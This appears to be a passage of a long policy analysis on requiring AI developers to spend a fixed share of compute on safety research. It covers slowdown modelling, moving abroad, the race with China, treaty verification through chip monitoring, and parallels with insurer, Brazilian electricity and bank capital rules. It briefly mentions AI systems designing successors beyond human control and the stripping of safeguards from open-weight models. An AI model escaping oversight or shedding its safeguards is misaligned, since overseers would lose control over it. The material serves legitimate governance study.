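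| Both minimums | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10% | About 20 months behind |

The safety minimum alone delays the frontier by at most 4.4 months, and it could even bring the frontier forward slightly if the company took the chips from customers. Most of the 20-month lag arises because the customer minimum removes that option and also takes half of the research compute. The two minimums together cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate delays, because the safety minimum then takes 25 of the 30 points left for research.

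The company would keep its existing models when the mandate started, so it would not fall back to where it was 20 months earlier. It would go on improving those models with a sixth of the compute. After about 20 months of growth, its capabilities compute would return to its level before the mandate. By the square-root rule, progress would be about 59% slower for as long as the mandate lasted, so a year's work would take about 29 months.

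A temporary rule would have a smaller long-run effect. The company would keep adding to its stock of chips while the rule applied, and could return most of them to capabilities research when the rule ended. AI Futures Project warns that compute held back under an international agreement could cause very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed, although it worries less about this with domestic rules. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, lists this kind of build-up among the ways restraint can backfire. A temporary rule would therefore mainly provide extra time, and its value would depend on how people used that time.

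### A slowdown at the wrong time

AI Futures Project tested its minimums on its own forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as *Automated Coder*, the full automation of software engineering. The group assumed the minimums would start at that milestone and ran the model with two forecasters' median assumptions.

In these results, the minimums made the later advances take longer, but most of the extra time came while models were still relatively weak. The group thinks this is the wrong time because the risk is greatest near the end, when progress is fastest. Extra time is also more useful then, since more capable models could do more of the safety research and help governments respond.

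A constant percentage has this effect because it lengthens every stage by the same factor. AI Futures Project gives 18 months as an example of the time between Automated Coder and a model that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Suppose those 18 months consist of three stages of 12, 4 and 2 months, which get shorter because better models speed up research. The plan leaves a sixth of the compute, so by the square-root rule each stage takes about two and a half times as long.

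| Stage | At full speed | Under the plan | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 months | 29 months | 17 months |
| Middle | 4 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Late | 2 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Two-thirds of the 26 extra months come in the early stage, and only 3 months come in the stage that worries the group most.

A government could start with a lower percentage and raise it later, but the late stage is hard to lengthen. Adding 17 months to that stage instead of 3 would mean slowing it almost tenfold. By the square-root rule, the company could then use only about a hundredth of its former capabilities compute, which is close to a complete halt.

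The group's rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old in AI research would be better timed. In the early stage of the example, the models a company couldn't use would be only slightly better than the ones it could. In the late stage, a nine-month-old model would date from the early stage, so the company would lose nearly all of the recent gains. AI Futures Project's simulations also show faster progress under this rule than under the compute minimums at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones. The public could often use a model before its developer could use it for research, which reverses the usual order.

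One reader of the plan objected that it would be hard to say when training ends, and so when the nine months begin. The objection has some force, because developers keep training models after release. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up without enough practical experience of whether the models behave as intended.

The Institute for Progress would use a trigger instead of a date or a constant percentage. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. Once a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to serving customers or to research that makes further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, and nothing would slow down before the danger appeared. But someone would have to measure the danger in time, and the tests discussed earlier often failed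 to do that.

AI Futures Project also sees reasons to start early. Officials would gain experience with weaker models, and a government that planned to wait for Automated Coder might change its mind or fail to notice that companies had reached it. The group's members have median forecasts for Automated Coder ranging from 2027 to 2030, and the median of its best-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to an update from the group. Governments may have to accept a badly timed slowdown in order to have any slowdown in place when it is needed.

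### Safety research that also improves capabilities

All these lags shrink if safety research makes models more capable. The table shows the lags for different assumptions about how much capabilities research one unit of safety compute is worth. The middle column covers the company that raised safety from 5% to 25% of its research compute, and the right-hand column covers the full plan, starting from 60% for capabilities and none for safety.

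| Value of safety compute for capabilities | Lag from raising safety to 25% of research compute | Lag from the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 months | 27 months |
| One-fifth, as AI Futures Project assumes | 2.0 months | 20 months |
| Half | 1.2 months | 13 months |
| As much as capabilities research | None | 7.6 months |

In the last row, the safety minimum has no effect on the frontier, and the remaining 7.6 months come entirely from the customer minimum. A supporter who mainly wants to slow AI down therefore has reason to prefer safety research that doesn't improve capabilities. Someone who mainly wants safer models should be less concerned about overlap between safety and capabilities research, since companies are more likely to use a safety method that also improves the product.

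Publication could increase the overlap. Suppose three companies of equal size each spend 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. If the 5% figure counts only what a company learns from its own safety research, each could gain up to another 10% from its two competitors. Adding the 5% that each is allowed to spend directly on capabilities brings the total to the equivalent of 20%, and the lag falls from 20 months to 12. The real gain would be smaller, because the companies would duplicate some work and hold back their most useful discoveries.

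A rule that blocked every improvement in capabilities would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith argues that the strictest forms of restraint can also stop the safety research they are meant to buy time for. Researchers can't test whether a method controls a more capable model until somebody builds one.

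## Can developers escape by moving abroad?

*Regulatory arbitrage* means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with lighter rules. Its success depends on whether a rule applies where a company sells its product or where the company makes it.

A drug sold in the United States needs FDA approval wherever it was developed. A company with laboratories in Switzerland needs the same approval to sell to Americans as one in New Jersey. Some American companies moved research to Britain in the early 1970s, but they still could not sell the resulting drugs at home without the FDA's permission. A reactor has to be connected to the customers it supplies, so a utility serving Ohio cannot avoid the NRC's rules by building its reactor in Korea, though it can build a gas plant instead.

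A safety share applies to the developer's own operations, which are easier to move. Suppose the imaginary company has to use 25% of its 400,000 research chips, or 100,000 chips, for safety. If the law counts only chips in the United States and the company moves 300,000 abroad, it has to use only 25,000 for safety. Its engineers could stay in California and use the chips abroad over a network.

To stop developers from escaping by moving abroad, Congress could count all the compute that a company and its affiliates control anywhere in the world. It could also let a company sell AI in the United States only if the company met the required share worldwide.

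| Rule | What it applies to | What a company gains by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Sales in the country | Perhaps cheaper research, but no way around approval |
| Reactor licence | A plant on its site | Nothing, since it loses the customers |
| Safety share of domestic compute | Chips in the country | A smaller duty for every chip it moves |
| Safety share of worldwide compute | Companies based in the country | Nothing unless it also moves its headquarters and ownership |
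| Safety share as a condition of sale | Any company selling in the country | Nothing unless it gives up the market |

Making a required share of safety effort a condition of sale is partly a form of market approval, because the regulator must be able to keep a company off the market. But the regulator would check the company's accounts, not its model. Auditors would need records from foreign data centres, and the governments there might refuse access. An AI regulator could treat missing records as a breach, just as the FDA can turn down an application that lacks evidence. But the threat of losing American sales would not work on a developer that has none, such as a foreign state laboratory.

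### Europe's drug standards rose

European drug regulation grew stricter over time, the opposite of the "race to the bottom" that might occur if governments relaxed their rules to attract companies. European regulators long demanded less than the FDA. As Carpenter and Ezell describe it, they accepted cheaper trials that measured fewer risks and benefits, let companies summarise their data instead of reporting it in full, and approved drugs more readily. Europe then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider its rules the stricter of the two.

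The size of the American market probably helped, because a company that wanted to sell there had to run trials to the FDA's standard anyway, so a lax rule in Europe saved it little. European patients also took the drugs that European regulators approved. After thalidomide injured children in countries that had approved it, their governments had a strong reason to tighten their rules.

Access to a rich market could make AI rules stricter in the same way. But a country that hosts a careless AI developer may not suffer the damage itself, so it has less reason to act.

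### How AI crosses borders

A developer with a data centre in one country can serve customers in any other. It can also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download this *open-weight* model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and no regulator can recall the copies.

In the autumn of 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An approval rule or safety share for Korean developers would not have applied to DeepSeek.

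The committee's November report, written with the House Select Committee on China, deals mainly with American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its Republican chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. A company can rename a model and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

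Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to the committees, neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

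A safety share that depends on sales would miss this use, because nobody sold Airbnb the model. To cover it, a law would have to make Airbnb or its server company responsible for checking how the developer divided its compute. Alibaba might decline to tell them, and if a model had been renamed, they might not know whom to ask.

A required safety share could also raise prices enough to drive customers abroad, even if the developers stayed. Suppose the imaginary company already uses 40,000 chips for safety and must raise that to 25% of all its compute. To do so without cutting its other work, it would need 280,000 more chips, which cost $5.6 billion a year. With annual sales of $12 billion, it would have to raise prices by about 47% to recover the cost, even if it lost no customers. If the 25% applied only to research compute, it would need 80,000 more chips, costing $1.6 billion a year, or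 about 13% of sales.

A 47% price rise would give many companies a reason to try a free Chinese model. The chairmen's findings show that these models are already good enough for some everyday work. But American companies adopted them with no safety share in force, so the findings do not show how many more would switch because of one.

Carpenter and Ezell expect countries with lighter rules to attract laboratories and data centres. They think common minimum rules matter far more for AI than for medicines, because a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was built. But they also see a drawback in uniform rules, since countries learn from each other's experiments. They cite Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which several other countries copied.

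### What makes leaving hard

Frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and cites research that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Governments can find the chips, keep them from particular buyers and count them.

The United States already restricts chip exports to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the limits just before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in November. It could similarly refuse chips to any country that invited developers to move there to avoid a safety share. That would be a new use of export controls, and it might anger friendly countries that want data centres for ordinary reasons.

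Moving existing chips is expensive. If the imaginary company shipped its 400,000 research chips abroad and they stood idle for three months, it would waste $2 billion. That is more than the $1.6 billion a year it would save by escaping a requirement to spend 25% of its research compute on safety.

Building new data centres abroad is much easier than moving existing ones. If a company's compute triples every year, two-thirds of what it will own a year from now is not yet installed, and it could install that share abroad while leaving its present data centres in place. A law that counted only domestic chips might therefore cover a shrinking part of the industry, even if no company appeared to leave at first.

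Skilled people are also scarce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. A developer that moved abroad would have to persuade enough of them to come or let them work remotely. If they worked remotely from the developer's home country, its government could still regulate them and their offices.

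The biggest developers also depend on American customers and investors, and would lose much of their income if they gave up the American market. An American company is therefore unlikely to move its whole business to avoid a moderate share, particularly if the law counts its compute worldwide. Competition from developers who were never under American law is a bigger problem for supporters of a share.

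### How far behind is China?

AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted completely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months. The estimates differ mainly because AI Futures Project accounts for the help Chinese developers get from copying American advances, which would soon run out after a halt.

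The House chairmen say the assumption that China is safely six months behind no longer holds in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their main evidence is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified the Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

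A five-month gap between the two models is within the four-to-eight-month estimate, so the example does not show that the lead has vanished. It does show that a short lead gives little protection once a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights. Anthropic could keep its model from the public, but five months later anyone could download a similar one and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute.

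The estimate for a complete halt also suggests roughly how fast China might progress without American help. If China would need 12 months to close a lead that American developers built in four to eight months, it would progress on its own at between a third and two-thirds of their speed. The table uses those speeds and the earlier square-root rule. Under that rule, raising safety from 5% to 25% of research compute slows progress by 11%, and AI Futures Project's two minimums together slow it by 59%.

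| American rule | China catches up if the lead is 4 months | If it is 6 months | If it is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | After 1 year | After 1 year | After 1 year |
| 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | Never | After about 5½ years | After about 2½ years |
| Safety raised to 25% of research compute | Never | Never | Never |

"Never" here means never at that independent speed. The real times could be shorter, because Chinese developers would keep copying while behind and might get more chips. AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone. Still, a moderate share slows the leaders far less than a halt does, and people often use arguments about a halt in debates over milder rules.

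### Slowing the leaders slows the copiers

The AI Futures Project argues that if the United States slowed down alone, China would slow down too, because it would have less capable American models to copy and less advanced American algorithms to steal. This contradicts the usual objection to acting alone, which assumes that China would continue at full speed.

The House chairmen provide evidence for part of this argument, but they draw a different conclusion. They say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models and reproduce the models' abilities. If much of China's progress comes from such copying, an American slowdown would slow China too. But the chairmen also describe state investment and subsidised compute, which would continue without American models.

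The type of rule determines how much an American slowdown would hold back developers who copy American models. Copying requires access to a model's answers, so a gate that delays release also delays copying of the newest models. A safety share would eventually leave less to copy if a company met it by taking chips from capabilities research, but each new model would still be available as soon as it was ready.

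The requirement to publish safety research has a similar drawback. American competitors would have to publish in return, but Chinese developers could read everything and publish nothing. AI Futures Project accepts that publishing all AI research would be less attractive if the United States did it alone than under an international agreement, so it would require publication only of research done with the compute set aside for safety.

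AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against theft by a determined government. If they rush to build a superhuman system, China might steal it soon afterwards. A slower company that used the time to improve its security could have a longer lead when the lead mattered most.

The group would let the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That safeguard works only if officials notice the threat in time, and China might keep its best models secret. A better model can also take months to release after the decision to move chips back into capabilities research.

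The case for the United States acting alone depends largely on which danger people fear most. Someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of their own models has reason to want American companies to be careful whatever China does, while someone more worried about a hostile government with better AI will see every month of lost lead as harmful. Many people fear both, so they have to judge how much a year of slower work would improve safety.

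### The companies' call for coordination

The employees' open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 and prompted AI Futures Project's plan. Willison counted 1,324 signatures. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter asks Washington to back international work on ways of pacing AI, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signers are especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan explains that a company that slowed by itself could fall behind less cautious rivals, so the companies want someone neutral to verify that they are all following the same rules. OpenAI also supported the work as a company. In a statement reproduced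 in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it says the world may at some point need to pace AI progress.

The letter is useful evidence that people inside the industry see competition as an obstacle to caution, but not that they would accept a particular share. A company can agree that tools should exist without spending anything, whereas giving up a fifth of its research chips would be expensive.

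### Agreeing on a share

Governments that wanted a common safety share would have to agree on a percentage and on what it is a percentage of. Money would be a poor basis because compute a government gives a developer for free might never appear in the developer's budget. A share of chips would avoid that problem, but officials would have to convert older and newer chips into a common unit. Banking supervisors faced a similar task when they set a common minimum ratio for bank capital.

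They would also need the same definition of safety work. Suppose two countries each have a company like the imaginary one, which could reach 25% on paper by relabelling 210,000 chips' worth of existing work. If one country rejects the new labels and the other accepts them, both governments can truthfully report a 25% share, but only the company in the stricter country will have moved any chips to safety work.

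The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but the suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Governments would also have to keep revising the threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

### The Paris Call and the talks with China

The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* of 9 November 2026 includes some of what a common rule would need (text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Its signers promise to work on shared methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to provide ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.

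The declaration comes closest to setting a share when developers promise to work on internal governance with "adequate resources". It does not define how much is adequate, and a company could meet the promise without changing its budget.

The Dutch text lists nine countries and nine companies as signers, including France, Britain, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to Stanciuc, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power.

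The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have been holding their own talks. In September, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that they would create a way to communicate about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at their November meeting in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. An incident channel could help build trust, but it is a much smaller step than letting the other side's inspectors count chips.

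### What the treaty drafts would check

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further than a safety share. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing chips and tracks new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms and pressure countries that stayed out, starting with measures such as sanctions and export controls.

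Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close supervision, with audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Permission to continue would therefore depend on tests that many researchers still consider immature.

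Neither draft requires a safety share, but a share would need some of the same inspections. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were and what they were being used for. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring would start by distinguishing running existing models from training new ones. That could help verify a minimum for serving customers, like the 70% that AI Futures Project suggests. But inspectors would have to look at the work itself to judge whether an experiment was safety research.

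AI Futures Project thinks its domestic proposals could also work internationally, but with stricter checks. An American company is unlikely to tamper with its own data centre equipment to deceive an auditor, but a government might, and it might also hide undeclared chips. The group therefore wants monitoring devices built into data centre networks and early action to prevent stocks of undeclared compute.

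AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement that makes all AI research public and delays superintelligence until 2040. Public research would make it harder to pass off capabilities work as safety work, because rival scientists in the United States and China could read it. American developers would also be able to read Chinese research in return for publishing their own. Each side would still need inspectors to find out whether the other was running unpublished experiments.

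## Which existing rules require a fixed share, and how have they worked?

Governments already impose minimum ratios on other industries. American health insurers must spend most of their premiums on care, Brazilian electricity companies must put part of their revenue into research, and banks in most countries must fund part of their lending with their owners' money. These rules resemble a required share for AI safety more closely than drug approval or reactor licensing does, because each sets a fraction and lets the company decide how to reach it.

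Some writers on AI have already drawn on bank supervision. Anthropic likens its resident assessors to bank examiners, and Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with stress tests. The studies of insurers, electricity companies and banks do not discuss rules for AI, so the comparisons between a safety share and the three ratios are inferences from how the ratio rules work.

| Rule | What counts towards the ratio | Share of what | Minimum | Who checks |
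|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health insurance | Medical claims and quality improvement | Premiums, less taxes and fees | 80% or 85% | Federal health department |
| Brazilian electricity | Research and development | Net operating revenue | 0.5% or 1% | ANEEL, the electricity regulator |
| Basel accords | Owners' capital | Assets, weighted by risk | 8% | Each country's bank supervisor |

### American health insurers

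The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set a minimum *medical loss ratio*, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical claims and on improving the quality of care. The minimum is 80% for plans sold to individuals and small employers and 85% for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. For example, if an insurer subject to the 80% minimum collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on care, it owes $1.

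Insurers report their figures every year for each state and type of customer, and federal examiners audit some of the reports. According to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026), the calculation now uses a three-year average, and insurers have refunded $14.4 billion since 2012. The rule does not cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, which leaves out about two-thirds of people insured through their jobs.

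Congress hoped the rule would lower premiums. But the rule caps an insurer's profit only as a percentage of premiums, so an insurer below the minimum gains nothing by keeping medical costs down. Suppose an insurer collects $100 per customer, pays $72 in claims and spends $10 on administration, including the staff who bargain with hospitals. It can respond to an 80% minimum in several ways.

| Response | Premium | Claims | Refund | Administration | Profit |
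|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $100 | $72 | None | $10 | $18 |
| Pay the refund | $100 | $72 | $8 | $10 | $10 |
| Cut the premium | $90 | $72 | None | $10 | $8 |
| Bargain less and let claims rise | $100 | $80 | None | $9 | $11 |

A lower premium might attract more customers, which the table ignores. Otherwise the insurer does best by letting hospitals charge more.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, tested whether insurers behaved this way. Using financial reports from 2005 to 2013, they compared companies whose average ratio before the law was below the new minimum with companies that already met it. If both groups would otherwise have continued on their earlier paths, any new gap between them after 2010 shows the effect of the rule.

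Insurers selling to individuals had been about 8 percentage points below the minimum on average, and their ratios rose by 7.3 points more than the comparison predicted. Their claims costs rose by about 7% on average, from 5% in the first year to 11% by 2013. Premiums may have dipped at first, but Cicala and colleagues found no lasting reduction. In the employer market, where fewer insurers were far below the minimum, claims costs rose by about 2%, though this estimate is imprecise.

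Other parts of the law took effect at the same time, such as the right of young adults to stay on their parents' insurance. If the affected insurers had attracted sicker customers, their claims would have risen without the rule. But even if their enrolment had grown by 20%, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than the old ones to explain the rise, so the rule is the more likely cause.

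Claims may have risen because insurers paid higher prices for the same treatment, or because they offered more generous cover, which would have benefited patients. The data do not include what patients paid themselves, so the two effects cannot be separated. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced patients' own costs.

McCue and Hall took a more favourable view in a brief for the Commonwealth Fund. Refunds for 2012 were $513 million, half the previous year's, and insurers kept cutting administrative and sales costs. But refunds also fall when insurers reach the minimum by paying more for care. Cicala and colleagues also found that administrative costs fell, but took this as a sign that insurers were making less effort to control claims.

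A minimum can also lead companies that exceed it to lower their share. Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers’ Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, found that plans on both sides of the minimum moved their ratios towards it. An unusually high ratio tends to fall the next year anyway, which could explain part of this movement. Cicala and colleagues used five-year averages to avoid this problem and saw little change among insurers above the minimum.

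### Administrative costs relabelled as care

In April 2010, before the rule took effect, Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the Democratic-led Senate Commerce Committee had found that WellPoint, one of the largest insurers, had already reclassified more than half a billion dollars of administrative expenses as medical. WellPoint said it would work with regulators but did not comment on whether it had changed its accounts.

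The vaguest category in the ratio is quality improvement, which includes programmes to prevent medical errors or keep patients from returning to hospital. *Health insurers' use of quality improvement expenses* (Born, Sirmans and Steinorth, 2023) covers insurers in the employer market from 2010 to 2018. Reported quality spending rose as insurers approached the minimum, jumped at the minimum and declined above it. Spending on genuine quality programmes would be unlikely to follow that pattern, so some insurers probably used the category to reach the minimum.

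Federal examiners found more direct evidence. The health department explained in the Federal Register (2022) that some insurers paid doctors and hospitals "bonuses" if the insurer missed its ratio or its profits exceeded a set level. The insurer then counted the bonus as a medical claim, so its customers got no refund. Insurers were most tempted to do this when they belonged to the same group as the hospital, and some of the money went to a parent company that treated no patients. Davenport notes in *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting* that such payments inflated claims by 30% to 40% in some cases.

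Other insurers had recorded marketing, lobbying and general overheads as quality improvement. Many could not accurately work out how much of a shared cost counted as quality improvement. Insurers also had leeway in reporting ordinary claims, because each year's figures include an estimate of bills that have not yet arrived. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a study that found insurers had overestimated these bills, which reduced or eliminated the refunds they owed.

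In 2022, eleven years after the minimum took effect, the department tightened the definitions. A bonus now counts only if it depends on a measurable standard of care. Quality spending must relate directly to quality work, which rules out expenses such as office rent, wall art and company parties. The department admitted that it would still struggle to find improper bonuses, because insurers report only totals for each state and market and don't describe the bonus schemes.

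Insurers seem to have met the rule mainly by paying out more money, with relabelling explaining a smaller part of the rise that Cicala and colleagues measured. Spending on quality improvement was only about 1% of premiums, and administrative costs fell by much more than reported quality spending rose. This part of their evidence is weaker because detailed figures for these categories began only in 2010.

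### What the insurers' rule suggests for AI

A developer below its required safety share would have a similar reason to tolerate waste. Suppose the imaginary company with a million chips uses 100,000 to test its models for dangerous abilities, and better software would let it run the same tests on 60,000. Without a rule, the company could use the other 40,000 to improve its models. Under a 25% minimum, it would have to find other safety work for them, so it would have less reason to pay engineers to write the software. Managers who care about safety would still want the extra research those chips could do, but managers who only want to comply would leave the tests as they are.

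Relabelling would probably be a bigger problem for AI than it was for insurers. Most of an insurer's ratio is bills from outside doctors and hospitals for treating particular patients. Insurers still misreported, mostly in the small part of the ratio that depended on judgment. Safety research happens inside the company and produces no such bills. In the earlier example, the AI company relabelled 210,000 of the 250,000 chips.

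An AI regulator could adopt the health department's rule for shared costs, which excludes expenses that an insurer would have had even if it did no quality work, such as its office building. The regulator would exclude experiments that a developer would have run anyway for commercial reasons. That would disqualify much of the work on reducing false answers, since customers already want accurate models. But the regulator would find it much harder to judge whether a developer would have run an experiment than whether an insurer would have rented an office.

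The refund roughly resembles AI Futures Project's proposal to let companies meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. A company that fell short could donate the shortfall at the end of the year instead of inventing projects to use it up. But a nonprofit would need enough researchers to make good use of a sudden donation of compute, while an insurer's customers can simply spend their refund.

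### Brazil's research levy

Brazil's rule is closer to a safety share in one respect, because it requires companies to do research. The updated text of the law, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (2000), requires electricity distributors to invest at least 0.5% of their net operating revenue in research and another 0.5% in energy efficiency. Most generating companies and all transmission companies must invest at least 1% in research. Wind, solar, biomass and small hydroelectric producers are exempt.

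Brazil's research levy raises about 2 billion reais a year from customers' electricity bills, according to an audit by the federal audit court (TCU). The electricity companies spend part of the money on their own projects under ANEEL's supervision, and the rest goes to a national science fund and the energy ministry. In the roughly twenty years to 2019, the companies' programme put more than 7.5 billion reais into projects, according to *Avançando na cadeia de inovação pelos projetos de PD&I do setor elétrico* (Sanches, 2019).

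There is little evidence on how much of this research companies did only because of the law. A company that already spent 0.8% of its revenue on research would need to add only 0.2% to reach 1%, yet it would report the full 1% as programme spending. Comparing this research with what companies did before 2000 would not answer the question, because many companies' operating contracts already required some research then.

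The electricity research group GESEL (2023) observes that the industry had little tradition of investing in innovation, which suggests that much of the research would not have happened without the levy, at least at first. GESEL credits the levy with encouraging a culture of innovation but finds its results unsatisfactory in technology ready for commercial use. The levy may therefore have increased research without producing much that companies wanted to sell or adopt.

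One explanation is that companies choose safe, unimportant projects when a regulator has to accept each one as genuine research. *Programa de P&D da ANEEL* (Castro, Cassiolato and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the programme and proposed improvements. Congress had already tried to make the research more useful in 2015 by requiring the programme to prioritise practical results.

The court's auditors also found that ANEEL lacked computer systems for managing the programme, and that neither the science fund nor the ministry systematically tracked what companies had paid in. The regulator's own internal audit had already found several failings. The TCU made its recommendations more than twenty years after the law was passed, and expected them to increase collections, strengthen ANEEL's internal controls and improve the measurement of results. In September 2023, ANEEL revised the programme's procedures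 and adopted an innovation plan for 2024 to 2028 (ANEEL, 2023).

In 2021 Congress diverted part of the research levy to reduce the effect of pandemic debts on electricity bills.

The clearest lesson for a safety share is that a government can tell whether the rule has increased safety work only if it recorded what each developer was doing beforehand, using the same definition. WellPoint's early reclassification suggests that this record should start before companies know the details of the rule. Otherwise a developer could raise its reported safety work in advance by reclassifying what it already does.

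Brazil's trouble with cautious projects could also recur. A developer that wanted to be sure of credit would favour experiments that auditors already recognised as safety research over unusual ones that might be more valuable but harder to classify. Auditors could reduce this problem by judging whole research programmes instead of single experiments, but they would then need to know much more about the science.

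The imaginary AI company has annual sales of $12 billion, so 1% of revenue would be $120 million, compared with the $4 billion it would owe under the one-third rule. Brazilian electricity companies also recover the levy through regulated prices, so they have little to gain from avoiding it. An AI developer has no guaranteed price and would have much more reason to resist the requirement or relabel other work to meet it. Brazil's experience is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a share large enough to affect their main business.

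### Bank capital and risk weights

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and repaid its debts. Suppose a bank makes $1,000 of loans, using $80 from its owners and $920 from depositors. If borrowers fail to repay $50, the owners lose $50 and the depositors lose nothing. The bank lends out the owners' $80 along with the deposits, rather than spending it or keeping it in a vault.

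In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed that internationally active banks would need capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, after multiplying each asset by a *risk weight*. The first accord assigned these weights using a few broad categories.

| Asset worth $1,000 | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Government bond from an OECD country | 0% | None |
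| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | $16 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $40 |
| Loan to a private company | 100% | $80 |

Average capital ratios at large banks in the main industrial countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. This favours the Basel accord, although a bank can raise its ratio either by adding capital or by holding assets with lower risk weights. With $80 of capital, it can make $1,000 of company loans or $2,000 of mortgages, because mortgages carry half the weight.

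The broad categories also encouraged banks to take more risk within each one. A loan to a strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one but paid less interest, so banks had reason to sell the safer loans and keep the riskier ones. Banks could also move loans into separate companies that borrowed from investors for short periods. The banks promised to provide cash if the investors withdrew, and under the 1988 accord a promise lasting less than a year needed no capital. In 2007 many investors withdrew, and banks had to take back assets that their capital ratios had left out.

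The second accord, in 2004, made the weights more precise by letting large banks estimate risk with their own models, but this also gave banks a new way to reduce the requirement. The committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and published the results in 2013. Differences between the banks' models could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points at some banks.

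After the financial crisis, the committee raised the requirements and added a simpler *leverage ratio* of 3%, which ignores risk weights. It later limited how far banks' own models could reduce the risk-weighted total. The leverage ratio limits how much a bank can gain by exploiting errors in the weights. The weights are still needed because, under the leverage ratio alone, a bank would have reason to choose the riskiest assets, which need no more capital than safe ones.

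A safety share would need weights too, if only to compare different kinds of chip. Suppose a company owns 500,000 old chips and 500,000 new ones, and each new chip does three times as much work. If the law counts chips equally, the company can meet a 25% share by giving its safety researchers 250,000 old chips, which provide only 12.5% of its computing capacity.

Weighting different kinds of safety work would create a similar problem. If time spent studying a model's inner workings counted double, developers would do more of that work even when other research was more urgent. With equal weights, they would favour whatever was cheapest. Regulators could use a second, cruder measure as a check, as in banking. For example, they could require a minimum number of safety staff alongside a minimum share of compute.

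### How countries changed the Basel rules

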